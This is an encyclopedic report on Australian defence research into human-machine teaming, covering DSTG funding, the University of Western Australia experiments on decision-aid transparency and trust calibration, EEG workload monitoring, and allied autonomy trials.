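# Australian Defence Science and Technology Group research on human-machine teaming and trust in autonomy

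## DSTG and its research partners

The Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG) is the research organisation inside Australia's Department of Defence. According to the Australian Department of Defence (2024), it advises the department and the Australian Defence Force (ADF), develops technology for them and maintains research partnerships with allied governments. Some of its work happens close to operations. In *Partnering with Joint and Operations Analysis Division*, DSTG slides from about 2016, Hanlon counted 121 operations analysts in deployed headquarters over fifteen years, along with 165 urgent projects for current operations. Admiral Mark Hammond, the Chief of the Defence Force, told reporters in August 2026 that a defence scientist was aboard the first time he went to sea in an Australian submarine (Australian Department of Defence, 2026).

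DSTG has researched autonomous systems since 2015. Part of this work concerns human-machine teaming, in which people and automated or autonomous systems share a task. (Some researchers call this "human-autonomy" or "human-automation" teaming.) The central question in the teaming research is when a person should rely on the machine. DSTG studies this question with Australian universities, defence companies and allied laboratories.

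### Why trust became a research problem

Military interest in autonomy starts with the need for a larger force. *Aligning for advantage* (2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, argues that the ADF needs greater mass but cannot afford to get it from more crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, and would struggle to find the crews. An uncrewed vehicle that needs a controller for every hour it runs does little to ease a shortage of people. Fewer people are needed when one person supervises several vehicles at once, but that person cannot check everything the vehicles do. According to Hanlon, the allied trials that DSTG was planning around 2016 had this arrangement as an objective, with "minimal operator interaction".

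Australia already had plenty of automation. In the slides, Hanlon cites the container terminal at Port Botany, fully automatic from April 2015, and the mining company Rio Tinto's autonomous trucks, drills and trains. Hanlon credits the University of Sydney's field robotics centre with a part in both. Christopher Pyne, then Minister for Defence Industry, said the ADF could not simply borrow such machines because they work in controlled environments, while Defence operates in uncertain ones, OpenGov Asia reported.

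In *Where next for autonomy research?*, published on 14 October 2020, DSTG said that the autonomous systems then available were not smart enough, were not robust, and did not have operators' trust. Robert Hunjet, the defence scientist quoted in the article, distinguished autonomy from remote control. He did not count a teleoperated drone or tank as autonomous because it has "no ability to make its own decisions or task itself". By that standard, "we are yet to see true autonomy fielded in the ADF", Hunjet said, although the ADF had flown uncrewed aircraft for years. Hanlon's slides list 6,200 missions and 32,000 flying hours for the ScanEagle drone alone in Afghanistan between 2007 and 2012.

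The machines have advanced since Hunjet's remark in 2020. In August 2026 Hammond described Ghost Shark, a large uncrewed submarine, as using artificial intelligence to behave much as a crewed submarine would, including by keeping clear of other mariners. But Hunjet's three complaints still summarise the research fairly well. "Smart" covers a machine's ability to make sense of its surroundings and to work towards a goal alone or with others, for instance in a swarm. "Robust" covers its behaviour when inputs are strange or missing, as when an enemy jams GPS. On trust, DSTG wanted interfaces that reduce the operator's mental load and machines that explain their decisions in more or less detail depending on how busy the operator is. It also expected trust to grow as operators repeatedly saw a system perform well, and it linked this to research on verification and on new ways of testing machines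 that learn.

### What the researchers mean by trust

Everyday talk of "trusting" a machine runs together several things that the research keeps apart.

Trust calibration means matching a person's reliance on a system to what the system can do in a given situation. A drone operator calibrates well by accepting the software's identification of a truck in open desert but checking the same kind of identification in a smoke-filled street.

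Misuse means accepting automated advice that is wrong. For example, a watch officer misuses software by sending a patrol boat after a contact the software has marked as hostile when the officer's radar picture shows a fishing vessel.

Disuse means rejecting correct automated advice, as when the same officer dismisses an accurate warning of a diver near the wharf because the software has raised false alarms all week.

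Transparency means showing an operator a system's planned actions, the reasons for them and their predicted results. For an uncrewed submarine, a display would show the planned route, the shipping it avoids and the expected arrival time.

Assurance means evidence, gathered before and during use, that a system will behave acceptably. For a robotic supply truck, it might consist of trial results and service logs showing that the truck stops whenever it loses its radio link.

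Calibrating trust to a system's overall reliability does not help much unless the operator can also tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. Suppose a decision aid, meaning software that recommends an option and leaves the choice to a person, gives ten recommendations and eight are right. An operator who accepts all ten commits misuse twice, while one who rejects all ten commits disuse eight times. An operator who knows the aid is right 80% of the time might accept eight recommendations but pick them at random. On average, this operator would accept 1.6 wrong recommendations and reject 1.6 right ones, for a total of 3.2 errors, compared with two from accepting everything. Transparency is supposed to help operators tell which recommendations are right, and DSTG scientists and university psychologists have run experiments to test whether it does.

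Official statements often take a simpler view of trust. In a shorter version of the 2020 article, the Australian Department of Defence (2020) reported Hunjet's view that trust is critical to the technology's uptake. That is surely true, since soldiers won't use a machine they distrust. But uptake is a poor measure of calibration, because operators who accept every recommendation have taken up the technology completely and will also act on its mistakes. An intervention that only raises trust should reduce disuse and increase misuse, and whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Acting on a false lead wastes an hour in a search for survivors but may kill a civilian in a decision to fire.

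Most of the laboratory evidence is also not about autonomy in Hunjet's strict sense, because it comes from studies of decision aids, which do not task themselves. A decision aid falls somewhere between a remote-controlled vehicle and a self-governing one, so findings about decision aids should be applied to self-governing vehicles with some care.

### Who pays for the research and who does it

DSTG's own trusted autonomous systems strategic research initiative, also called Program Tyche, received the first dedicated funding and began on 1 July 2015 under Jason Scholz. According to Hanlon's slides, it aimed to put DSTG and its partners among the world's top five in the field within seven years, but the slides include no way to measure this. The programme had four themes. One, "Trustworthy Partners", covered trust of machines, mixed teams that outperform all-human ones, and the "mission command"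 of machines, which is the military practice of giving a subordinate the intent and leaving the method open. Another, on resilience, included new ways to certify systems for ADF use. The other two covered machine reasoning and robots that learn and evolve.

Scholz's slides had already announced plans for a larger partnership, a Defence Cooperative Research Centre (CRC), in which companies, universities and the Department of Defence would work on joint projects. The government established it in 2018. Australian Defence Magazine's *First Defence CRC for Trusted Autonomous Systems formed* lists the founding members as BAE Systems Australia, RMIT University, the munitions and drone company DefendTex and the Department of Defence, which DSTG represented. The centre was to receive A$50 million over seven years from the Next Generation Technologies Fund, a Defence programme for early-stage research,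 to deliver trustworthy machines "based on advanced human-machine teaming concepts". According to the Australian Department of Defence's *First Defence Cooperative Research Centre Formed*, the centre had its headquarters in Queensland and three initial projects, led by BAE Systems on land, Thales Australia at sea and Lockheed Martin in the air. GrantConnect, the federal grants register, lists the award as closed and non-competitive.

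Companies led from the start, and the output reflects this. Defence Connect reported that by about 2024 the centre had delivered 23 projects and two "common-good" activities, with the federal A$50 million paying for six of the projects and one of the activities. The article is admiring and relies heavily on the centre's chief executive, Glen Schafer. The only other funder he named was the Queensland government. Most of the projects it describes are vehicles, sensors or software, such as teams of underwater vehicles for clearing mines, a former patrol boat with autonomous controls, and a system for allocating radio spectrum. Few look like studies of trust. The common-good work comes closer, because it produced guidance on regulation, ethics and assurance that any developer can use.

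The centre's present status is unclear. Under the Defence Science and Technology Group's description of the programme, each centre would run for five to seven years, with one possible extension of up to three. A centre that opened in 2018 would therefore finish its ordinary term by 2025 and any extension by 2028. Around 2024, Schafer was already calling the centre's guidance products a "legacy" and hoped that it could "continue to play a role". At some point the company also dropped "Defence CRC" from its name, and an undated Queensland Government directory entry lists it as *Trusted Autonomous Systems Limited (TAS)*.

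DSTG has funded research on the human side separately, through the Human Performance Research Network (HPRnet). It set up HPRnet in 2016 with A$4 million from the Army over four years, and in 2019 added A$4 million from the Next Generation Technologies Fund to bring in the Air Force and Navy, according to DSTG's *Defence expands future-focused human performance research* (2019). Universities could win up to A$500,000 per study. They submitted 116 proposals from 28 institutions, nearly twice the number in 2016, according to DSTG's *Growing the network of human performance specialists* (2019). The new money would have paid for eight studies at the maximum amount. HPRnet also covers physical fitness and resilience, so not all of those studies would have concerned machines.

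HPRnet money has to stay in Australia. The Defence Science and Technology Group told applicants that a foreign university may join a project if it brings its own funds. Cooperation with the United States therefore rests on separate agreements. In May, apparently of 2016, Hanlon's division signed an agreement on research funding and review with the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, which funds basic science. The division also worked with the Air Force Research Laboratory and the US Navy on air combat simulation, and planned joint autonomy trials with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand defence scientists.

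Among the universities, Western Australia matters most to this report because it was an early member of HPRnet and its psychologists ran transparency experiments with DSTG. RMIT helped to found the CRC and, with the University of Melbourne, contributed to the air combat simulation. The University of New South Wales also belonged to HPRnet, and was DSTG's partner for a 2015 symposium on the long-term future of trusted autonomy, which used disaster relief as its test case. DSTG's information pack *Human Performance Research network* lists the other early members as Curtin, Deakin, Canberra, South Australia and Victoria University, all included for their expertise in human performance.

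One newer channel for collaboration is a Centre for Advanced Defence Research in robotics and autonomous systems, which showcased 22 projects and 11 universities in August 2024, according to the University of Adelaide's *CADR-RAS 2024 Showcase* (2024). Another is the Western Australian Government's *Collaborative Research Grant*, whose cost DSTG shares. The grant requires each university applicant to bring an industry partner, and its eighth round closed in October 2026.

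### The 2026 strategy and the first Defence Research Centre

On 4 August 2026 the government released a new ten-year plan for this work. The Australian Department of Defence's *Launch of the 2026 Defence Innovation, Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) lists six priorities: long-range fires and hypersonic weapons, high-energy lasers, autonomous systems, quantum technology, artificial intelligence and undersea warfare. The 2024 strategy's "Trusted Autonomy" priority became "autonomous systems" in 2026, a change that the trade outlet EX2 noted in *Defence launches the 2026 Defence Innovation, Science and Technology Strategy*. Artificial intelligence became a separate priority.

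The missing adjective is weak evidence that trust research was demoted, because the adjective meant little in 2024.

The Australian Department of Defence's *Accelerating Asymmetric Advantage* (2024) defined "Trusted Autonomy" as secure and resilient AI-enabled capabilities that can track and intercept targets and support "rapid, supervised decision-making". The word "supervised" is the definition's only reference to a human operator. Tanya Monro, the Chief Defence Scientist, called the department's new strategy "an evolution, not a revolution". The department's summary of it, *2026 Defence Innovation, Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), includes AI-enabled decision support among the technologies that Australia must bring into use quickly. The trust experiments bear most directly on that kind of system. Monro also told reporters that AI is "a tool in the hands of the expert", whereas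 DSTG wrote in 2020 of robots as teammates. One answer at a press conference is weak evidence of a change in thinking, although treating AI as a tool does call for different research from treating it as a teammate.

The first Defence Research Centre changes less for this research. These centres are a partnership model from the 2024 strategy. Each has its headquarters on one university campus, runs for five years with a review in the fourth, and brings companies and academics into a secure research environment. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) announced on 3 August that the first centre will study operational energy, and the competition to choose its lead partner was only then beginning. Defence had planned two centres for 2025–26. A later centre could take up autonomy, but the first has no obvious place for this research.

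Demand from industry may matter more. A fact sheet from the Australian Department of Defence (2026) lists both developing autonomous systems and "Test and Evaluation, Certification and Systems Assurance" among the government's 2026 industrial priorities. Buyers need help with testing and assurance, and in November Ferguson (2026) was still asking in *Embracing autonomy in the land domain* how anyone validates the many autonomous systems now on the market.

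Outsiders can examine only the part of DSTG's work that Defence has cleared for public release. Under the 2024 strategy, Defence keeps classified, sensitive and bespoke research for itself and opens other work to partners. DSTG required every paper with a Defence co-author at the 2023 Defence Human Sciences Symposium, an academic meeting, to be fit for public release. The published record therefore probably overrepresents university experiments with invented scenarios relative to tests of equipment in service. When a line of experiments stops appearing in print, a reader cannot tell whether DSTG ended the work or classified it.

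## Laboratory experiments on transparency and trust

The published experiments most directly relevant to trust calibration come from the University of Western Australia in Perth, where the psychologist Shayne Loft and colleagues have run many versions of one computer task. Participants choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send to search an area, and a decision aid called the Recommender advises them. Its advice is usually right, and the researchers vary how much of the reasoning behind the advice participants can see.

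### The vehicle-selection task

Each vehicle has three scores: the minutes it needs to reach the search area, how easily third parties could discover it, and the fuel it would burn. Lower is better on all three. The weight given to each score varies by mission, so speed may matter most in one and concealment in another. The map also shows four hazard symbols, such as rain or traffic, each marked with the score it changes and by how much. A hazard affects a vehicle only if it lies on that vehicle's path. The Recommender offers one vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B. The participant has between 24 and 60 seconds, depending on the experiment, to pick one and then gets immediate feedback on the choice.

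Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, describe a mission with weights of 20% for time, 40% for discoverability and 40% for fuel. The choice is between a ground vehicle and a drone, and a hazard on the drone's path adds 14 minutes to its journey. The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the ground vehicle burns less fuel and the drone is harder to discover. Each is then better on 40% of the weight, so time decides between them. The ground vehicle needs 32 minutes. The drone would need 20, but the hazard raises that to 34, so the ground vehicle wins with 60% of the weight. If the Recommender adds only 10 minutes for the hazard, it estimates 30 minutes for the drone and wrongly makes it Plan A.

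The display affects how easily a participant can catch this mistake. The low-transparency version shows only how heavily the Recommender weights each score, so the participant has to calculate the final scores from the map. The medium version adds a bar for each vehicle's final score. The drone's bar would show 30 minutes, and a participant who added 20 and 14 would see that this was wrong. The high-transparency version also shows the original 20 minutes, the hazard symbol and the 10 minutes added. The map shows 14 next to the same symbol, so the participant only has to compare 10 with 14. If the Recommender had left out the hazard, the symbol would be missing from the bar.

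Some of the Recommender's arithmetic mistakes do not make its advice wrong. A ground vehicle that needed 25 minutes would be faster than the drone whether the drone needed 30 minutes or 34, so the Recommender would still pick the right vehicle. The researchers include missions like this so that participants cannot do well by rejecting the advice whenever they spot an error.

The task gives transparency a very good chance of working. The researchers script the Recommender's mistakes, the display shows them accurately, and the correct figure is always on the map. A system that learns from data may have no list of sums to display, and a real operator's map can be wrong. The experiments therefore test whether people make good use of an accurate explanation, but not whether engineers could build a fielded system that supplies one.

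### Three levels of transparency

The displays follow the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2014. It builds on Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands them and then projects what will happen next. The SAT model applies these stages to what an operator should know about a machine:

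- Level 1 is the machine's current state, goals and proposed action.
- Level 2 is the reasoning behind the proposed action.
- Level 3 is the predicted outcome, including the chance of failure and the uncertainty in the prediction.

In the Perth task, low transparency corresponds roughly to Level 1, medium to Levels 1 and 2, and high to all three. The match at Level 3 is loose, because the high-transparency display projects how hazards will change the scores but gives no measure of uncertainty. An operator may not always need every level. Bhaskara (2017) notes in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* that Chen and colleagues thought someone short of time might need only the proposed action and its predicted result.

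In a review for DSTG, Adella Bhaskara found only five studies that had compared levels of transparency. Showing a machine's reasoning generally improved performance. In one of the five, by Mercado and colleagues, it raised acceptance of correct advice by 11 percentage points, to 87%. Adding information about uncertainty raised the figure to only 89%. In some of the other studies, extra information worsened operators' performance. Bhaskara concluded that the evidence did not make clear how much information to show or what kind.

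### The first Australian experiments

DSTG's own early results were also discouraging. In a 2021 experiment, Bhaskara and colleagues, including Loft, studied the management of several uncrewed vehicles. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports that greater transparency in that experiment made participants more inclined to agree with the aid, less likely to reject wrong advice, and worse at telling right advice from wrong.

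Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, added a small financial penalty for checking the automated advice with a calculator. They also used payments to make some decisions riskier than others. When more was at stake, participants checked more and rejected more of the wrong advice. Greater transparency did not make their decisions more accurate, but they checked less and no longer took extra time over risky decisions. Loft and colleagues count this as a benefit, which is reasonable if the display made the calculator unnecessary. However, participants may have checked less because they had become complacent, which is hard to rule out when accuracy did not change.

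### Reliable and unreliable aids

People tend to rely more on an aid the more often it has been right. Gegoff and colleagues tested whether transparency could correct for this by helping people judge each recommendation separately. They randomly assigned 193 students and members of the public to an aid that was 65% or 90% reliable and to a medium- or high-transparency display. Each participant completed 120 missions and also had to say, for each mission, whether the Recommender's figures were accurate.

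With the medium display, participants handled correct recommendations less well when the aid was unreliable, but this difference disappeared with the high display. The researchers concluded that transparency had removed the extra disuse that an unreliable aid causes. Their scoring complicates this conclusion, because participants had to accept a correct recommendation and correctly judge the figures behind it to get credit. Someone who sent the right vehicle but missed a harmless arithmetic error was scored as failing, which would not normally be called disuse. The pattern held when the researchers looked only at the 90 missions that were identical for both reliability groups.

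Transparency did not remove misuse. Among participants with the high display, those using the more reliable aid rejected 65% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 76% for those using the less reliable one. Participants using the more reliable aid with the medium display rejected 67%. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on disuse, because the more reliable aid gave each person at most 12 wrong recommendations and the overall test for an interaction between reliability and transparency was not significant. The finding comes from a narrower comparison that the researchers had planned in advance. They attribute it to people scrutinising a display less when the aid has a good record, but they did not track where participants looked.

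Participants rated their trust in the more reliable aid at 3.14 out of 5 and in the less reliable one at 2.30. Transparency changed how people used the less reliable aid but did not affect either trust rating, which is a good reason not to use trust questionnaires to measure calibration.

### Separating judgement from agreement

A display can raise accuracy by helping people judge advice, or just by making them agree more often with an aid that is usually right. Signal detection theory separates these effects. Let H be the rate at which a person accepts right advice, and F the rate at which the same person accepts wrong advice. The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

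Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Bias: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity is zero for someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often, and it rises as the person gets better at telling them apart. A negative c means the person leans towards agreeing with the aid.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, report the figures needed for an example. In the first of their two experiments, 73 students worked with an aid that was right 80% of the time. At low transparency the average H was 0.88 and the average c was −0.30. Since z(0.88) is about 1.175 and the two z-values must add up to 0.60, z(F) is about −0.575, which makes F about 0.28. At high transparency H was 0.92 and c was −0.48, and the same steps give an F of about 0.33. For every 100 missions, this implies:

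| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 70.4 | 73.6 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 14.3 | 13.4 |
| Correct choices in total | 84.7 | 87.0 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 5.7 | 6.6 |

This is only an illustration based on group means, which hide large differences between people. At high transparency, participants accepted significantly more correct advice and had a significantly stronger bias towards agreeing. The differences in sensitivity and correct rejections were not significant, so the experiment gives no good evidence that the display improved their judgement.

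More agreement can still be beneficial. In the illustration, high transparency prevents about three wrongful rejections for each additional wrong recommendation accepted. This is a net benefit unless accepting wrong advice does more than about three and a half times as much harm as rejecting right advice. In the task, the two errors are equally bad because both send the wrong vehicle. But if the Recommender were right only about half the time, the same shift towards agreement would have almost no benefit.

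### Attempts to reduce misuse

The Perth researchers have tried several ways to make people scrutinise advice more carefully, with little success.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested whether displaying an automated aid's confidence improved performance. They gave 131 students 200 missions each with an aid that was right 75% of the time. For about half the students, the aid also displayed whether it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and the students learned that these labels meant it was right 90% and 60% of the time. The labels were accurate, but they had no overall effect on performance. Students rejected 74% of the aid's wrong recommendations when it was somewhat confident, compared with 64% when it was highly confident, but they also accepted fewer of its correct ones. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

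An older study by McGuirl and Sarter found that confidence information helped pilots deal with icing in flight. The accuracy of the low-confidence advice may explain the difference. In that study it was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot could do well by always rejecting it. In Perth, even the less confident advice was right more often than not, so rejecting all of it would have done more harm than good.

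Transparency helped in the 2024 experiment. Among students who saw no confidence labels, acceptance of right advice rose from 85% to 91%, and sensitivity rose from 1.79 to 2.18. Rejection of wrong advice rose only from 72% to 73%. These averages imply that the students chose the right vehicle on about 82% of missions with the low-transparency display and 86.5% with the high-transparency one. The same students had chosen correctly on 84% of their practice missions, without any aid. The comparison is rough because they had only 20 practice missions and were still learning. Even so, the aid was less accurate than its users, and its advice seems to have been of little value until they could see how it reached its answers.

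Reminders did not work either. In Tatasciore and Loft's *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), whenever participants' trust was inappropriate, the system told them to take their time and check the display carefully, but their accuracy did not improve.

A more radical idea was to remove the recommendation but keep the supporting information, since people who have to decide for themselves might study it more closely. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 142 students, who each completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. Without recommendations, students were slightly better at spotting inaccurate figures (94% against 93%), a difference too small to matter much in practice, but worse at the task itself, choosing the right vehicle on 85% of missions instead of 89%. The extra information raised accuracy significantly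 only when it came with a recommendation, though the test for an interaction between the two was not significant.

The aid's recommendations in this experiment were right 82.5% of the time. Students working alone did better than the aid, and students working with it did better still. This is a modest example of a human-machine team outperforming either member alone, and a reason not to withhold advice just to keep people alert.

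### Letting people choose

In 2025, Tatasciore and colleagues let participants choose between the low- and high-transparency displays on each mission. Someone who asks for information should be more likely to read it. In the first experiment, 73 students chose the high-transparency display on 39% of missions. They chose it more often for missions they had rated as difficult, but no more often for those with a larger financial penalty for error. In the second, 88 students chose it on 43% of missions, and 21 never chose it. The high-transparency display involved no extra wait and added little clutter, so participants were probably reluctant because of the effort of reading it.

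Choice did not improve accuracy in either experiment. The first was a weak test, because fixed high transparency had not improved sensitivity either. The researchers suspected that they had weakened the usual effect by mixing the two displays within a block and letting participants preview each mission, so they removed both features for the second experiment. High transparency still made no difference in the first 50 missions, but in the last 50, participants who used it had better sensitivity than those who used the low-transparency display. If that result holds up, people need practice before a detailed display helps them, and short experiments with beginners may understate its value.

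To see whether transparency helps overall, Tatasciore and colleagues combined these two experiments with four earlier ones that used the same or a very similar task. On average, high transparency improved sensitivity, sped up correct decisions, reduced perceived workload and increased trust. It also increased the bias towards agreeing with the aid. Accuracy improved because participants accepted correct advice more often, but they did not reliably get better at rejecting wrong advice.

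The average covers only part of the Australian evidence. All four of the earlier experiments had found better sensitivity with high transparency, so Bhaskara's 2021 experiment, where sensitivity fell, cannot have been among them. Pooling experiments that share a task makes sense, but the result should not be treated as the effect of transparency in general.

The average may also hide differences between people. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) reports that transparency improved accuracy only among participants who were better at controlling their attention. Military operators who have passed a demanding selection process might therefore benefit more than students. In earlier experiments in the series, however, transparency did not offset the harm done by time pressure or a second task, and operators commonly face both.

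### DSTG's part and the missing operators

DSTG's documented involvement varies from paper to paper. DSTG scientist Bhaskara co-wrote the two 2021 papers. The 2023 and 2024 papers credit "Australian Defence" with advice on the displays but do not say which part of Defence gave it. Gegoff and colleagues say that DSTG experts advised on the displays for their 2025 experiment. The 2025 paper on self-chosen transparency also credits DSTG with advice and lists it among the authors' affiliations.

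DSTG's known financial contribution is small. The University of Western Australia's grant record for *Investigating automation transparency effects on UXV command and control* lists A$24,190 from DSTG to Loft, Jason Bell and Brittany Lock between April 2018 and June 2020. All three co-wrote the 2021 paper on decision risk, so the grant probably supported it. The Australian Research Council, which funds university research, paid for the 2024 experiment and the 2025 studies of feedback and attention through a fellowship for Loft.

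HPRnet, Defence's human performance network, had a project on transparency in command and control. DSTG's outline, *Adapting the Transparency of Autonomous Systems to Optimise Human-Autonomy Teaming*, describes two studies planned for mid-2020 to mid-2022. The partners included Bhaskara at DSTG, researchers in Perth, Melbourne and Oregon, and the international arm of the US Office of Naval Research. The University of Western Australia lists a project of the same name, which ran from October 2021 to October 2023 with A$92,564 from the Office of Naval Research. All five of its investigators co-wrote the 2025 paper on self-chosen transparency, which suggests the paper came from this project.

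The outline promised guidelines for designing transparent systems and for testing them with ADF operators in realistic simulations. The fellowship's GrantConnect entry similarly includes tests with experts in field settings, along with air traffic control and submarine tracking tasks. But the participants in the published vehicle-selection experiments were mostly students, and in 2025 Tatasciore and colleagues still recommended realistic simulations with experts for future research.

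Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that other researchers' studies of experts, in fields such as nuclear plant control and ship navigation, generally support transparency. They also point out that those experts often watched over an automated system and stepped in when necessary, whereas the Perth students accepted or rejected one recommendation at a time. An operator supervising several uncrewed vehicles would be doing much the same job as the experts.

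## Prototypes, field trials and assurance

A transparent display gives an operator more to read, which is little help to someone already overloaded. Researchers at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Canberra, working with DSTG's Justin Fidock, instead set out to build software that monitors the operator and moves tasks between person and machines as the operator's workload changes.

### Adaptive task allocation

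The project was part of HPRnet, and UNSW's *Trusted human-autonomy teaming in teleoperations* gives its schedule as 2017 to 2020. The Defence Science and Technology Group's *Trusted Human-Autonomy Teaming in Teleoperations* describes the intended user as an operator directing several robots that gather intelligence for ground troops.

The design is a loop in which sensors record the operator's brain activity (by electroencephalography, or EEG), heart signals, speech and movement. Software uses features of these signals, such as the strength of a particular brain rhythm, to estimate the operator's mental state. A parallel process estimates the state of the task and its surroundings. An allocation step then divides the work between human and machine, and the next round of measurements shows the effect on the operator. UNSW's slides list learning, optimisation and trust as components of this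 step but don't give a rule for combining them.

*Characterization of Indicators for Adaptive Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2022), a UNSW review, divides the allocation decision into when to change and how. In its example, a pilot flies a drone that guides ground robots to earthquake victims. Finding few victims indicates a problem but not its cause, so the software also needs data on whether the robots are colliding or scattering, whether the pilot's interventions help, how the pilot is coping and how demanding each task is. The software gives the robots more autonomy if the pilot is overloaded and less if the pilot's attention has drifted.

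These remedies are opposites, so a wrong estimate can make matters worse. Fernandez Rojas, Debie and colleagues (2020) note in *Electroencephalographic Workload Indicators During Teleoperation of an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* that earlier research linked a stronger theta rhythm both to heavier mental demands and to falling alertness. Software that mistook drowsiness for overload would take work away from someone who needed more of it. The project planned to combine several sensors, which should help. The machine may also be unable to do the task it receives. Operators tend to be busiest when a mission is going badly, which may also be when the robots most need help.

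### What the teleoperations project published

Fernandez Rojas and colleagues, including Fidock, tested the first part of the loop. Sixteen people each flew a simulated drone that guided four ground robots to a destination. The researchers created four conditions of varying difficulty by delaying the video and vehicle data by one or nine seconds and dropping few or many video frames. A 14-channel headset recorded EEG. Software cut the recordings into ten-second windows, measured three brain rhythms on each channel and kept 19 of the 42 measurements. A classifier used these to identify the condition about 82% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

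The classifier learned to recognise communication conditions rather than workload directly. Participants' average workload ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, differed significantly only between the easiest condition (4.4) and the hardest (5.9), so the classifier may have separated some conditions that felt about equally demanding. The windows also overlapped by half, so a random split would have put pieces of the same recording into both the training and the test data and inflated the score.

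The researchers did all of this analysis after the sessions. They did not measure trust, and no software reallocated tasks. UNSW's plan was to end with a "trust-aware" loop and then a fully integrated system, but Fernandez Rojas and colleagues left adaptive automation to future research.

The plan's goal was also to raise trust rather than calibrate it. Its last hypothesis was that more effective missions would improve the commander's trust in autonomy.

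### The Adelaide project

Fidock also works with Anna Ma-Wyatt at the University of Adelaide. They and UNSW's Hussein Abbass wrote a 2018 conference paper on predicting human performance. The University of Adelaide's *Building successful hybrid human/AI teams* describes a project on people who analyse geopolitical information. The team is modelling how analysts gather information, taking account of training, experience and the interface, and wants to represent this in a form an AI system can use. Analysts should also be able to see how the AI collected and analysed the information they gave it.

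This could be more useful to an AI teammate than a general estimate of workload. A system that detected that an analyst had not opened a relevant report could direct the analyst to it, whereas a brain rhythm would show at most that the analyst was tired. So far the university has described its aims and a modelling framework but has given no results. The next stage is dialogue between analyst and AI.

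### Autonomous Warrior 2018

DSTG and its allies took more measurements at Autonomous Warrior 2018, a field trial held that November at Jervis Bay, New South Wales. It was the largest activity of its kind that western allies had ever conducted, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2018). It included the final event of a research effort under The Technical Cooperation Program, through which Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States share defence research. Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *Autonomous Warrior 2018* lists DSTG, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) among the leading participants.

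The allies had built shared control software called AIM, which combined 22 components from 14 organisations in all five countries (Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2019, *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018*). One component suggested where operators were most likely to detect a threat. It was called the Recommender, like the decision aid used in Perth, but was a different tool. Another component used an on-screen human figure to brief operators and explain recommendations on request.

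DSTG evaluated AIM in six live trials and seven simulated ones. In the live trials, which covered smuggling, protection of a military unit and an attack on a base, an experienced operator used the software while seven experts from Australia, Britain, the United States and Canada watched and rated it. In the simulated trials, each an hour long with 35 tasks, the experts used it themselves. AIM allowed one operator to manage 17 uncrewed vehicles, six of them real.

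On average, the teams completed more than 92% of the mission. They took about 100 seconds to respond to intruders and answered commanders' questions with over 95% accuracy. Workload was acceptable, although operators dropped some lower-value tasks. All seven experts thought AIM could shorten response times, and six thought it could reduce the number of operators. Pongracic and colleagues give no results for operators working without AIM, so these remain expert opinions.

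Trust ratings "varied somewhat". Pongracic and colleagues suggest this was because the system was immature, the experts did not fully understand it, or both. Distrust of immature software would be well calibrated, but experts who misunderstood good software would need training. To distinguish these explanations, DSTG would have had to measure misuse and disuse, as the laboratory studies did.

In other parts of the event, DSTG scientists, the Navy and companies including Ocius and Thales demonstrated uncrewed vehicles hunting mines and submarines, according to DSTG's *High-fives for autonomy on the high seas*.

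### The AUKUS trials

AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, has run trials of AI and autonomy since April 2023. Naval Technology reported that in the first trial, at Upavon in England, a swarm of drones used jointly developed AI to detect and track military targets.

A later trial in Australia tested the robustness of American and British robotic vehicles. They carried out missions such as scouting a route while Australia subjected them to electronic warfare, lasers and GPS interference, according to Dstl's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration*. The trial aimed to find weaknesses in the vehicles and their sensors, although its title began with "Trusted Operation". Dstl gave no failure rates and did not mention measuring operators' trust.

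DSTG took part in another trial at Project Convergence, an exercise hosted by the United States. Drones from the three countries shared the same airspace and helped a human operator locate, disable and destroy ground targets, according to Dstl's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*. In the same series of trials, an officer authorised an Australian drone to make a simulated strike once the target had been verified, GPS World reported. Dstl says that AI reduced the time needed to identify targets, but gives no figures for the time saved, the AI's errors or how many of those errors operators caught.

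The maritime trials have mostly tested long-distance control. In October 2024, operators at Jervis Bay controlled systems off the American coast, and operators in the United States controlled systems near Jervis Bay, according to the Australian Department of Defence. In 2025, personnel in Australia operated a very large uncrewed submarine in the United Kingdom, according to the Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year’s successes as they look ahead* (2026). Neither account names DSTG or reports a measure of trust. For 2026, the three navies planned common control software and a shared environment for simulating operations, which could make it easier to repeat trials and compare results.

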